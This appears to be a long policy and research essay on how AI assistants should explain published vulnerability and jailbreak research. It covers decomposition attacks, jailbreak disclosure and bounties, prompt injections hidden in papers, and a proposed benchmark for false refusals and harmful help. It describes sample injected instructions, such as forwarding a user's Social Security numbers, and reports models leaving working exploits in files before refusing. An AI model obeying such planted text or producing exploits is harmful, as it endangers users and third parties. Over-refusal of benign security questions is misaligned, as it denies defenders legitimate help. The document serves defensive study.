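Vague summaries can mislead the people they are supposed to protect, as an oversimplified summary of the Jenkins advisory would, but only if they are vague about facts that defenders need. The assistant should therefore state affected versions, conditions and fixes exactly, even though attackers can use some of these facts too.

Another objection is that the missing detail is often one click away, especially if the assistant provides the link. This is mostly right, because the omission hardly slows down anyone who can read the linked page. It may still reduce uplift slightly by stopping a few people who wouldn't know which part of the page mattered, and a defender needs only one click to find the detail. The objection doesn't apply when the source also omits the detail.

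The hardest objection is that an attacker can split a forbidden task into small requests that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues concede that their framework can't prevent this, because it rates requests one at a time. They cite the 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-backed group used Claude Code to show how minor requests can add up to an attack.

An assistant can rate each new answer together with what it has already said in the conversation. Someone who has received an explanation of the Hub flaw and a walkthrough of the code, and then asks for "just the last part", is making the sixth request. Saebo and colleagues found that models don't reliably become more careful in this situation. When GPT-5.6 Terra could see its earlier work on a flaw, it refused slightly fewer risky requests and completed slightly more of them. The test covered only 50 programs and one run, so the difference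 could be due to chance.

When requests are spread across many accounts, only the company might be able to see the pattern. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) concludes that tracking works if the company can tell which requests belong together. If harmless and harmful requests arrive in ways that look the same, stronger protection necessarily blocks more harmless ones.

The rule of adding nothing, unlike ratings, helps when an attacker spreads questions across many accounts. If every answer about a writeup stays within the writeup, all the answers together contain no attack content that the writeup lacks. The attacker could still combine several sources or ask programming questions that mention no source.

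### What the framework leaves open

Linder and colleagues relied on experts to rate requests by hand, but a product would need to rate millions of them automatically. They consider expected frequency especially subjective, because experts judge it based on where they have worked, and suggest using real data instead. They would also like to know how often people make a request for bad reasons, since a common request may be even more common among attackers.

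It is also unclear when technical complexity should decide a case. One published pair of requests has the same ratings except for complexity. The simpler is a request to export all of a company's customer records to an outside server without the usual approval, and the harder is a request to build a tool for testing a company's own systems. A hypothetical rule allows the first and refuses the second, a result few security managers would want.

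A larger gap is that the framework rates the request as if the model would comply in full. This helps an assistant decide whether to answer, but not how much detail to give. Linder and colleagues say their method could be extended to partial answers. Saebo and colleagues leave scoring actual answers to future work, which is harder because a model may answer differently each time. For published research, an assistant could rate its own draft. If it rated a walkthrough of the Hub code as medium risk, it could remove the parameters and rate the draft again.

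The framework also rates advice and action the same, though Linder and colleagues suggest separating them in future. Someone who reads an explanation of the Hub code still has to decide whether to use it, and on which server. But an assistant that can run programs might execute the code to see what it does, and if the address is wrong, it will attack a stranger's server. An assistant asked only to explain code should read it without running it, unless the user has provided an isolated test system and asked for a test.

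An assistant that takes actions can also refuse too late. Saebo and colleagues found 12 cases in which a model or its filter refused a task after the model had left a working demonstration or exploit among the files. A company that checks only the final message would count these as successful refusals.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* sorts possible targets into three groups: government, healthcare, power and transport systems, which assistants should never attack; obvious practice targets, which they may always attack; and everything else, which they should decide about from the context. That is a reasonable starting point for an assistant that takes actions itself, though it would also rule out authorized tests of a hospital's defences. In the hospital example, the assistant is only explaining an advisory, which involves no target, so hospitals' use of the product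 is no reason to withhold the explanation.

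## How should an assistant treat papers about attacks on AI models?

An assistant should explain a paper about attacks on AI models much as it would explain any other published attack research, without adding attack content that isn't in the paper. But the paper may describe how to get past the assistant's safeguards, and it may contain text that could steer the assistant as it reads.

Most of these papers study jailbreaks or prompt injection. Safety researchers use them to learn which safeguards fail, and developers use them to protect the chatbots they build. Regulators need them to check what companies say about their own models. After the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic promised some government partners more early access to its most capable future models (Quartz, 2026). Other officials will still depend heavily on published research, and many will need help reading it.

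### How long does a jailbreak keep working?

A programmer can often fix a software flaw by correcting a few lines of code. A language model has no such lines to correct, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. Its maker can retrain it or add a new classifier, but a variation of the same attack may still work.

People disagree about how serious this problem is. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied how 264 companies that sell AI products handle reports of flaws in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. Google states in its policy that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and can sometimes block a whole class of them after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's quick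 fix for the Amazon researchers' technique supports this view.

However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave also report that one of them combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A universal jailbreak works on many kinds of harmful request. Companies can probably block a particular attack quickly but struggle to stop every variation on it.

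A model is easier to fix than ordinary software in one respect. A company that runs a model on its own servers can protect every user at once, whereas the PHP fixes helped only the sites that installed them. This doesn't apply to open models that people have already downloaded.

An assistant can't reliably judge from a jailbreak paper's age whether the attack still works. It can't tell by examining itself either, because its maker may have blocked the attack with a separate classifier. It should say which model versions the researchers tested and when, and should not claim that an attack no longer works without a source.

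### What jailbreak researchers hold back

A researcher can publish how often an attack worked on each model and cite earlier papers on its components, but give the complete prompt only to the companies that make the models. Some authors also redact the harmful answers they obtained, delay publication, or share their data only with people who apply for it. These precautions make the results harder for other researchers to check. USENIX Security, a leading conference, asks authors to discuss the ethics of their work, but also to share their code and data or explain why they can't.

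Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI models, gives developers advance notice of the most severe weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks, if this is likely to reduce harm, but remains free to publish. It treats a weakness as a security vulnerability only if a specific fix exists and is feasible, among other conditions. That makes sense, because delaying publication achieves little if the developer can't fix anything in the meantime. But people who disagree about whether jailbreaks can be fixed will then also disagree about when to publish them.

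Researchers who want to warn a company may not find anyone to tell. Of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied, 36 percent had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, but only three of those accepted reports of them. Ten policies accepted reports of prompt injection, and four excluded them. One likely reason for the difference is that prompt injection can harm someone else, while a jailbreak, according to Google's policy, affects only the user's own session. However, a person who gets help with a weapon in that session can still harm other people.

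Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak. He says he included redacted evidence that the jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. This is one person's experience. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, so he has a stake in the subject as well as unusual knowledge of it.

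There are some signs that the reporting of AI flaws is improving. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of these flaws to CERT/CC, which has long coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. The tool still depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

### Bounties and secrecy

OpenAI treats prompt injections and jailbreaks differently. The public bounty program it launched in March covers prompt injections that hijack another person's AI agent at least half the time, but excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts some jailbreaks in a private program about biological risks, and in July it doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's main bug bounty now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026).

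Participants in the private program must sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the version that began in April, the agreement covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). A participant who found a serious weakness could not publish even a general description of it without permission.

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* also invited researchers to find universal jailbreaks in classifiers the company had not yet deployed, so that it could fix weaknesses before attackers had access. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants in Anthropic's program for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons may not disclose jailbreaks without consent, even resolved ones.

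Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 pays nothing but is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, since the program launched after the US government's export controls.

Secrecy causes a problem when one jailbreak works on several companies' models. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people who find a flaw in multiple AI services to report it to each company separately. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the secrecy agreements in the jailbreak bounties leave it unclear whether researchers may do so. They would let the agreements keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but allow researchers to report to governments and other affected companies, and to describe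 their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay.

Researchers can also earn money in sanctioned contests, such as one with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading companies (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

If the most serious findings are under non-disclosure agreements, a lack of published jailbreaks for a model is weak evidence that the model is safe. When a regulator asks about a model's safety record, an assistant summarizing the published research should mention this.

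### The six requests for a jailbreak paper

| Request | What the assistant should provide |
|---|---|
| 1. The gist | Which models failed, how often, and on what kinds of harmful request |
| 2. Who is affected and what to do | The versions tested, any fix the company has announced, and what developers who use the model can change |
| 3. How the attack works in principle | The general weakness and the threat model, meaning what the researchers assumed an attacker knows and can do |
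| 4. How to detect its use | The signs that monitoring can look for, and how well the tested defences worked |
| 5. A walk through the published prompts | The purpose of the prompts in general terms, without reprinting, rewording or repairing them |
| 6. Completing, adapting or running them | No working prompts, but help with planning an authorized test and interpreting its results |

The assistant can answer the first four requests in full. It should be especially careful with measurements, because a success rate means little without the number of attempts. If an attack works 5 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. A paper could truthfully report either figure, and a summary that gave only one would make the model look much safer or much weaker than it is. A prompt injection with a 5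 percent success rate would fall well short of the threshold for OpenAI's public bounty, but an attacker who could reach 50 agents would probably hijack at least one.

The fifth request needs more care here than it does for software. A plain-language paraphrase of exploit code doesn't run, but a paraphrase of a jailbreak prompt is another prompt, and it may work just as well. Even an example added for clarity could be a working attack. OpenAI's transformation exception, which lets a model paraphrase or translate text the user supplied, is therefore a poor fit for jailbreak prompts. The assistant should describe what a prompt is meant to achieve, not produce another version of it. Researchers have found that even summaries of safety papers can be misused, so the assistant should still write these summaries but leave the prompts out.

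An assistant that writes new prompts from a published technique is clearly adding detail. Those prompts can make an attack easier even when the technique is public, as Anthropic's draft severity scale illustrates. One of its measures is how easily attackers can find a technique. Any public technique already gets the highest score, so explaining it doesn't change that score. Another measure is how much effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, and finished prompts remove much of that effort.

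Developers sometimes legitimately need new attack prompts to test their own chatbots. The assistant can help them decide what to test, how many attempts to make and how to judge the answers. They can get the prompts themselves from datasets whose authors control access, or from a version of the model that its maker has approved for such testing.

### Instructions hidden in the document

A paper about prompt injection often quotes instructions that researchers used to mislead a model. The document may also contain a real injection, such as an instruction for the assistant to leave out the paper's limitations, praise its authors or add a malicious link to the summary.

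Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, quoted text, attached files, images, and tool outputs such as web pages have no authority by default, and the model must treat any instructions in them as information. Users can give such material some authority by saying so in their own words, for example by asking the model to follow the steps in a file, but asking for a summary doesn't give it any.

Users often paste an article without quotation marks, so it isn't obvious where their own request ends. The model should then work out where the pasted text probably begins and treat that text as quoted. OpenAI considers this especially important when the message is long enough that the user may have missed an instruction in it, and many security papers are that long.

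In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity and wants an email summarizing it for colleagues. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's email for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should write the summary, point out the instruction and ask whether the user meant to include it. It should not send anything unless the user asks again.

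The same approach works for a security paper. The assistant could write, "The appendix contains an instruction for AI models to leave out the study's limitations. I have not followed it." The user then knows where the instruction is and what it was meant to do. Someone who needs the exact wording, perhaps to write a detection rule, can find it in the original.

Reprinting the instruction would be an unnecessary risk, because another model may later read the summary. At the university security center described earlier, analysts used many of an assistant's draft reports word for word. An instruction copied into one of those drafts could have reached any other AI tool that processed the center's records.

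The assistant shouldn't refuse to summarize a paper on prompt injection because it contains example attacks, and it doesn't need to warn the user about each one, since the examples are what the paper is about. But it should mention any text that seems aimed at the assistant itself. If it can't tell whether a sentence is an example or a real attempt, it can say so, and it shouldn't obey the sentence in either case.

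An assistant should not treat text in a paper as permission. If a paper includes a statement that its readers are authorized researchers and that AI models may therefore write new jailbreaks for them, the assistant should give it no weight. The user may well be a researcher, but the statement isn't evidence of that.

Models don't always follow the rule on untrusted text, and OpenAI offers rewards for finding reliable prompt injections, which suggests that it expects some to work. Products should therefore limit the damage that successful injections can do. An assistant that only has to summarize a paper doesn't need access to the user's email. Without that access, a planted instruction could still distort the summary or add a bad link, but it couldn't make the assistant forward private messages.

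### Can a company's model be fair about its maker's weaknesses?

Critics could object that when people ask a model about its own weaknesses, the company that trained it has an interest in hiding them. For instance, ChatGPT might play down a paper about jailbreaking ChatGPT and cite safety as the reason. A summary that left out the worst result, or claimed without evidence that the problem was fixed, would be much harder to catch than a refusal.

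Companies have an incentive to play down attacks on their models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies grade the severity of jailbreaks in their own models, often by unpublished criteria, and look better if the grades are low. They also argue that companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a record of known risks could be used against them in court. This is evidence about how companies behave, not about what their models write in summaries.

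OpenAI's rules address part of the problem. The Model Spec forbids the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also promises that in products such as ChatGPT it will never use its hidden instructions to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.

But the rules leave some room for bias. The Spec's introduction lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among the company's goals. OpenAI says the introduction isn't a direct instruction to the model but should help resolve ambiguity in the rules. How much to say about a jailbreak paper is often ambiguous, so concern for the company's reputation could influence the answer without anyone breaking a rule. OpenAI could close this gap by stating that its reputation must never affect how a model describes research about OpenAI's products.

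A written promise would still need checking. Outside researchers could give a model two copies of the same paper, one about its maker's product and one with the names changed to a competitor's. If the model refused more often, omitted more or sounded more reassuring about its maker's product, the objection would be right. Similar answers to both copies would be good evidence that any caution was about the attack and not the company.

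A reader who suspects bias can also ask a competitor's model to summarize the paper. The competitor has the opposite incentive, so any point where the two summaries differ is worth checking in the paper.

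## How could an assistant's judgement be tested?

A test of how well an assistant handles published attack research should measure false refusals, harmful help, accuracy, advice on fixes and detection, and attack detail that isn't in the source, all in the same set of answers. An assistant can get a perfect score on one of these and still be useless or dangerous.

| Measure | An assistant that would score perfectly on this alone |
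|---|---|
| False refusals | Answers everything, including requests for finished exploits |
| Harmful help | Refuses everything |
| Accuracy | Copies the source word for word, with any attack code |
| Fixes and detection advice | Replies with patching and monitoring advice whatever the user asked |
| Added detail | Repeats the title and stops |

### Why one refusal rate misleads

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process. It also contains 200 questions that a model should refuse, such as how to kill a person, because a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score on the safe questions alone. A Mistral model refused fewer of the safe questions than GPT-4 did, but it also complied with more of the unsafe ones than any other model tested. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe questions.

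The benchmark by Saebo and colleagues, which asks models to find, demonstrate and exploit flaws in real programs, also includes both safe and risky requests. At their main risk threshold, 587 of the 1,290 requests are safe enough to answer and 703 are not. They combine the results by adding the share of safe requests a model answers to the share of risky ones it refuses, then subtracting 1. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always refuses or always helps scores 0.

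This is much better than a refusal rate, but a crude rule can still do well on it. A model that agreed to every request to find and explain a flaw, and refused every request for a demonstration or exploit, would score 0.733 without considering how dangerous any particular demonstration was. GPT-6 Astra came closest to that score, reaching 0.724 by refusing every demonstration and exploit but hardly any explanations.

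Ranking models by refusal rate can also put them in the wrong order. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about designing proteins, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. Grok 4.20 was the best at refusing risky prompts while answering harmless ones, yet it ranked seventh by refusal rate. Nine of 18 models also tended to hedge on the riskiest prompts and then help anyway, which a count of refusals doesn't measure. These problems aren't specific to biology.

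### Existing tests of refusals

Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of test to security. It defined the false refusal rate as the percentage of benign prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for unsafe ones. It measured this rate with harmless requests that sound like attacks, and tested models separately on real attack requests. Several models refused fewer than 15 percent of the harmless requests, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70 percent.

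Researchers still use the test, with some fixes. *PurpCode* (2025) replaced the test's original method of detecting refusals, a search for typical phrases, with a model that reads the answer, because the phrase search was less accurate. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 sets of malicious coding prompts, notes that CyberSecEval 2 reported no statistic for agreement among raters.

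*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of test prompts. One model produced toxic prompts and rewrote them as harmless ones, and three others voted on whether the results were harmless. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89, so the safer models were safer mainly because they refused more prompts of both kinds. The team also found that XSTest had become too easy, since Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of its safe questions. For their hard set, they kept only prompts that at least three leading models had refused, so it is good for comparing models but useless for estimating how often ordinary people get refused.

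Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) used the most realistic requests, 150 questions from a public security forum, in *Same Request, Different Boundary*. They classified each reply as a refusal by the model, limited help, full help, or a block by the provider. When asked 25 of the benign questions directly, eight models gave full help in 199 of 200 cases, compared with 75.3 percent for ambiguous questions. This suggests that some fairly recent models rarely refuse a plainly harmless security question. However, the eight did not include Claude Fable 5, whose filter prompted the complaints in June.

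*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* and a later study by Saebo and colleagues reported nearly opposite results in the same year. *A New Framework* found that six of eight leading models almost never refused offensive tasks against websites, and only GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused to any meaningful extent. Saebo and colleagues found that most closed models refused every demonstration and exploit. The tasks differed, but the products had probably changed too. In the later study, provider filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 99.5 percent of the closed models' refusals.

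| Test | What the model receives | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | One-sentence questions, mostly on everyday subjects | 250 safe, 200 unsafe |
| CyberSecEval 2, false refusal part | Harmless requests that sound like cyberattacks | 750 benign, with a separate attack set |
| OR-Bench | Model-written prompts on ten sensitive subjects | 80,000 safe, about 1,000 of them hard, and 600 toxic |
| RefusalBench | Protein design tasks at three levels of risk | 141, plus 15 that a model should refuse |
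| 3R-Bench | Real questions from a security forum | 50 benign, 50 ambiguous, 50 high-risk |
| CyberDualEval | Real vulnerable programs, with a short description for some tasks | 587 safer, 703 riskier |

None of these tests requires a model to summarize or explain a real document. CyberDualEval comes closest because it uses descriptions from public vulnerability databases, but the model has to work on the flaw, not explain the text. Some benchmarks do test reading. Bhatt and colleagues mention CyberBench, which includes summarizing security texts, and the threat-report tests described earlier use real reports. But those benchmarks measure skill and don't count harmful help. Someone would have to combine the two kinds of test to find out how well an assistant handles a request to explain an exploit writeup.

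### Testing models against their makers' rules

A refusal is false only if the company's own rules would have allowed an answer, so a test also has to check behaviour against those rules. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) did this in *SpecEval*. They split three sets of rules (OpenAI's Model Spec, an early constitution for Claude and Google's rules for its Sparrow chatbot) into 118 statements. GPT-4.1 wrote test prompts for each statement, and the team kept 20 per statement, or 2,360 in all. They collected answers from 16 models and had other models judge whether each answer followed the rule.

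Their main measure uses a company's own model as the judge, because a company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules as its own judge applies them. Anthropic scored 81.6 percent, OpenAI 75.9 and Google 64. The models are now old, and each company faced a different set of rules, so a lower score may partly mean that a company wrote stricter rules. A company's model and judge could also misread a rule in the same way and agree perfectly.

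Judges can take a rule too literally. One of OpenAI's rules required models to give only generic advice in an emergency and to admit their lack of training, so the judges marked down models that explained how to perform CPR, even though the person needed it. The same could easily happen with published attack research. A judge who read OpenAI's ban on "strategic insights" literally could fail an answer that told an administrator why most public exploits didn't work.

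OpenAI has since published its own version. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that compliance rose from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and was 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The test has 596 prompts for 225 points in the Spec. Fewer than three prompts per point is far too few to show how a model treats six kinds of request about many kinds of document, and Guo and Wolfe call the test low-resolution. It also uses simple everyday situations without any tricks. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* tests 205 rules from Anthropic and 197 from OpenAI under more pressure, using hostile conversations over several turns.

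OpenAI's way of checking its scoring instructions is well worth copying. For every prompt, the team wrote sample answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked that the judge reached the same verdicts when following the instructions. When the verdicts differed from the labels, someone looked for the mistake, which could be in the instructions, the judge or the human label.

An assistant can follow the rules and still show poor judgement, especially where the rules are unclear, as they are about walkthroughs of published exploit code. A test should report results for such requests separately, because nobody can say whether refusing them is a false refusal.

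### A design in seven steps

The following design would fill the gap with documents that are already public. The numbers are only a suggestion.

1. Collect 54 real documents: three of each of six kinds, at each of three ages. The kinds are advisories, exploit writeups, proofs of concept, malware and incident reports, academic papers on attacks on software, and papers on attacks on AI models. The ages are under a month, about a year, and at least three years. A few should describe a fix that the maker later replaced, as happened with PHP2Shell, to see whether the assistant finds the current one.
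2. Write the six requests for each document, which gives up to 324. Some documents contain no code to walk through.
3. Before anyone sees an answer, have experts decide whether each request deserves full help, limited help or a refusal, and record separately what the company's rules say. They should also list the facts that a correct answer needs. For the old Jenkins advisory, these would include both fixed version numbers and the fact that an attacker needs a login.
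4. Make three versions of each request: a plain one, one that asks for the same thing in words that sound more like an attack, and one that adds a stated role, such as "I'm on the security team." That makes 972. If an assistant treats the versions differently, the wording or the role must be the cause, apart from chance.
5. Ask every version five times in a new conversation, for a total of 4,860 answers per assistant. An assistant that refuses a certain request one time in five has an 80 percent chance of getting through a single run without refusing it.
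6. Repeat some requests later in a conversation. Yang and colleagues found that full help with ambiguous questions fell from 75.3 to 57.8 percent when the conversation began with an invented refusal of the same question. Benign questions were hardly affected. A person who hits one false refusal and keeps trying may therefore meet more of them if the subject is borderline.
7. Run everything through the product that people actually use, including its classifier, and record whether the model or the filter refused.

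The last step matters because testing only the model would have missed nearly all the refusals by closed models in CyberDualEval. Campbell, whose team studied student defenders' requests, also calls for testing whole systems, not just outputs. Testers should use an ordinary account and, where possible, a verified one, to see how many false refusals verification removes.

What counts as a refusal depends on the task. Saebo and colleagues stopped and recorded a refusal whenever a filter passed a request from Claude Opus 5.5 to an older model. That rule would be too harsh for reading tasks, because the older model is usually good enough for them. A tester should score the answer the user finally gets and record the switch separately.

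### Raters and how much they agree

Defenders and attack specialists should both rate the answers, without knowing which assistant wrote them. Defenders can judge whether an answer is accurate and whether they could act on it. Attack specialists can mark anything usable that isn't in the source, and estimate how much work it would save an attacker. Somebody has to remove product names and notices before the raters see the answers, though experienced raters may still recognize an assistant from its style.

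If three people each spent five minutes on every answer, rating all 4,860 answers by hand would take 1,215 hours per assistant. Rating only one answer to each of the 972 requests would take 243 hours. A model could grade the rest, provided its ratings agreed well with the people's on the answers both had graded.

People agree much more on whether a model refused than on how dangerous something is. In XSTest, two annotators gave the same label to between 93.8 and 98.4 percent of answers, depending on the model. Saebo and colleagues had three security experts score how dangerous each demonstration was on a four-level scale, and two experts chose the same level only 52.5 percent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.615, below the 0.667 that Weidener and colleagues cite as the recommended minimum for even tentative conclusions.

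The scores are still useful, since two experts agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky 82.4 percent of the time. But the scoring page let the experts see a model's opinion before giving their own, which could have increased their agreement. A new test should leave that feature out.

The experts behind the five-dimension framework had similar trouble. Linder and colleagues report that the experts disagreed on whether extracting data from a certain Windows file takes an apprentice's skill or a practitioner's. They recommend combining ratings from several people.

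However, combining ratings hides the disagreement, and so does dropping the difficult cases. Yang and colleagues kept only questions that all three of their experts accepted, which makes the labels more reliable but may remove some of the borderline requests where judgement matters most. It would be better to keep the disputed requests and score each assistant twice, once with the defenders' labels and once with the attack specialists'. If the two sets of labels rank the assistants differently, the test can't show which has better judgement, and the testers should say so when they report the results.

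### A scoring example

Suppose two assistants each receive 1,000 requests, of which they should answer 900 and refuse 100. Assistant A is cautious, wrongly refusing 90 requests and giving 2 harmful answers. Assistant B wrongly refuses only 18 but gives 8 harmful answers.

Whether A or B is better depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a false refusal. If a false refusal has a weight of 1 and a harmful answer has a weight of *r*, A's weighted total is 90 + 2*r* and B's is 18 + 8*r*. The totals are equal when 6*r* = 72, so A is better only if *r* is greater than 12.

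| Cost of a harmful answer | Assistant A | Assistant B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 58 | B |
| 12 | 114 | 114 | Equal |
| 50 | 190 | 418 | A |

A score that seems neutral also gives relative weights to harmful answers and false refusals. On the combined score that Saebo and colleagues use, B beats A by 0.90 to 0.88. But with nine times as many safe requests as risky ones, that score counts a harmful answer as exactly nine times as bad as a false refusal. Anyone who thinks a harmful answer is 20 times as bad should prefer A.

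The mix of requests matters even more. Test designers include many risky requests so that they have enough to measure how assistants handle them. Suppose that only 1,000 in a million real requests are risky, as in the earlier filter example, and that both assistants make mistakes at the same rates as before. A then wrongly refuses 79,920 more requests than B, and B gives 60 more harmful answers than A. A is now the better choice only if a harmful answer is more than 1,332 times as bad as a false refusal, up from 12 times in the test. A company that considers a harmful answer 100 times as bad would choose A based on the test results and B based on the real mix.

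That isn't enough to prefer B, because attackers can also choose which assistant to use. If they learned that B helps more often, they would send it more requests, and the mix would change. The numbers are also small, so the difference between 2 and 8 harmful answers could be partly luck. If B's usual number were 5, the ranking on the test would flip at 24.

Accuracy can reverse the result. Suppose 5 of A's answers and 20 of B's name the wrong fix, and each mistake is as bad as five false refusals because an administrator wrongly believes the server is safe. B's 15 extra mistakes are then as bad as 75 false refusals, which is more than the 72 it saved by refusing less, so A is better at any cost ratio.

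A real scoring system should also weight mistakes differently for different requests. Refusing to tell someone under attack which version to install is worse than refusing to explain a ten-year-old flaw to someone who is curious. Since nobody knows the right weights, a test should report the counts and the weights at which the ranking reverses, so that readers can apply their own.

### What only people and real use can show

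The estimates of harm in the example are guesses, and a trial could replace some of them with measurements. Researchers could give administrators several advisories and a set of practice servers, then record how long they take and whether they install the right fix. One group would work without an assistant, a second would have a good one, and a third would have the same assistant set to refuse one request in ten. Comparing the last two groups would show how much false refusals slow administrators down or lead them to install the wrong fix. The effect might be small if people open another assistant, or large if they give up.

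The novice trial suggested earlier, in which an assistant explains a writeup but writes no attack code, would do the same for harmful answers. Raters can judge whether an answer looks useful to an attacker, but only a trial can show whether someone manages to use it.

Other questions need data from real use. A test can't show how often people make each of the six requests, how often a refused user rephrases the question, or whether one person is using many accounts to collect small pieces of an attack. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps both in evidence from a model's behaviour, which outsiders can often collect, and in evidence about a developer's internal processes. Companies could narrow one gap by letting independent reviewers read a random sample of blocked requests, with personal details removed. The reviewers could then estimate what share of blocks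 were correct, which a test can't measure because it depends on the real mix of requests.

Real data also has limits. People reading ordinary logs can't tell who was a defender, whereas this was known in the competition that Campbell and colleagues studied. People who have learned that an assistant blocks security questions may also have stopped asking them.

### How much of the test to publish

If the whole test set is public, companies can train their models on it, deliberately or by accident, which will raise scores without improving judgement. Attackers could also study which wordings get through. The answers are the most sensitive part, since the worst of them would be working attack content that raters have labelled as such.

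Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could use their benchmark to study models' limits, but think this is unlikely. They released it for lawful, authorized research and warned against misuse. Those terms won't stop a criminal, but most of the underlying flaws were already public. Yang and colleagues don't release functional exploit results.

Publishing old requests from a test about reading would give attackers very little, because the documents are already public and most of the requests are ordinary. The testers could publish the method, the scoring instructions, the raters' disagreements, all the totals, and the first four requests from earlier rounds. They should keep the current round private and never publish harmful answers. A second team could check a sample of the ratings under a confidentiality agreement, because otherwise outsiders would have to take the results on trust.

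Even a private test doesn't stay private for long, because running it through a real product sends every request to the company being tested. Testers therefore need new documents for each round, which shouldn't be hard to find when so many vulnerabilities become public every month. New documents also make the test more realistic, because a model can't have learned about them in training.
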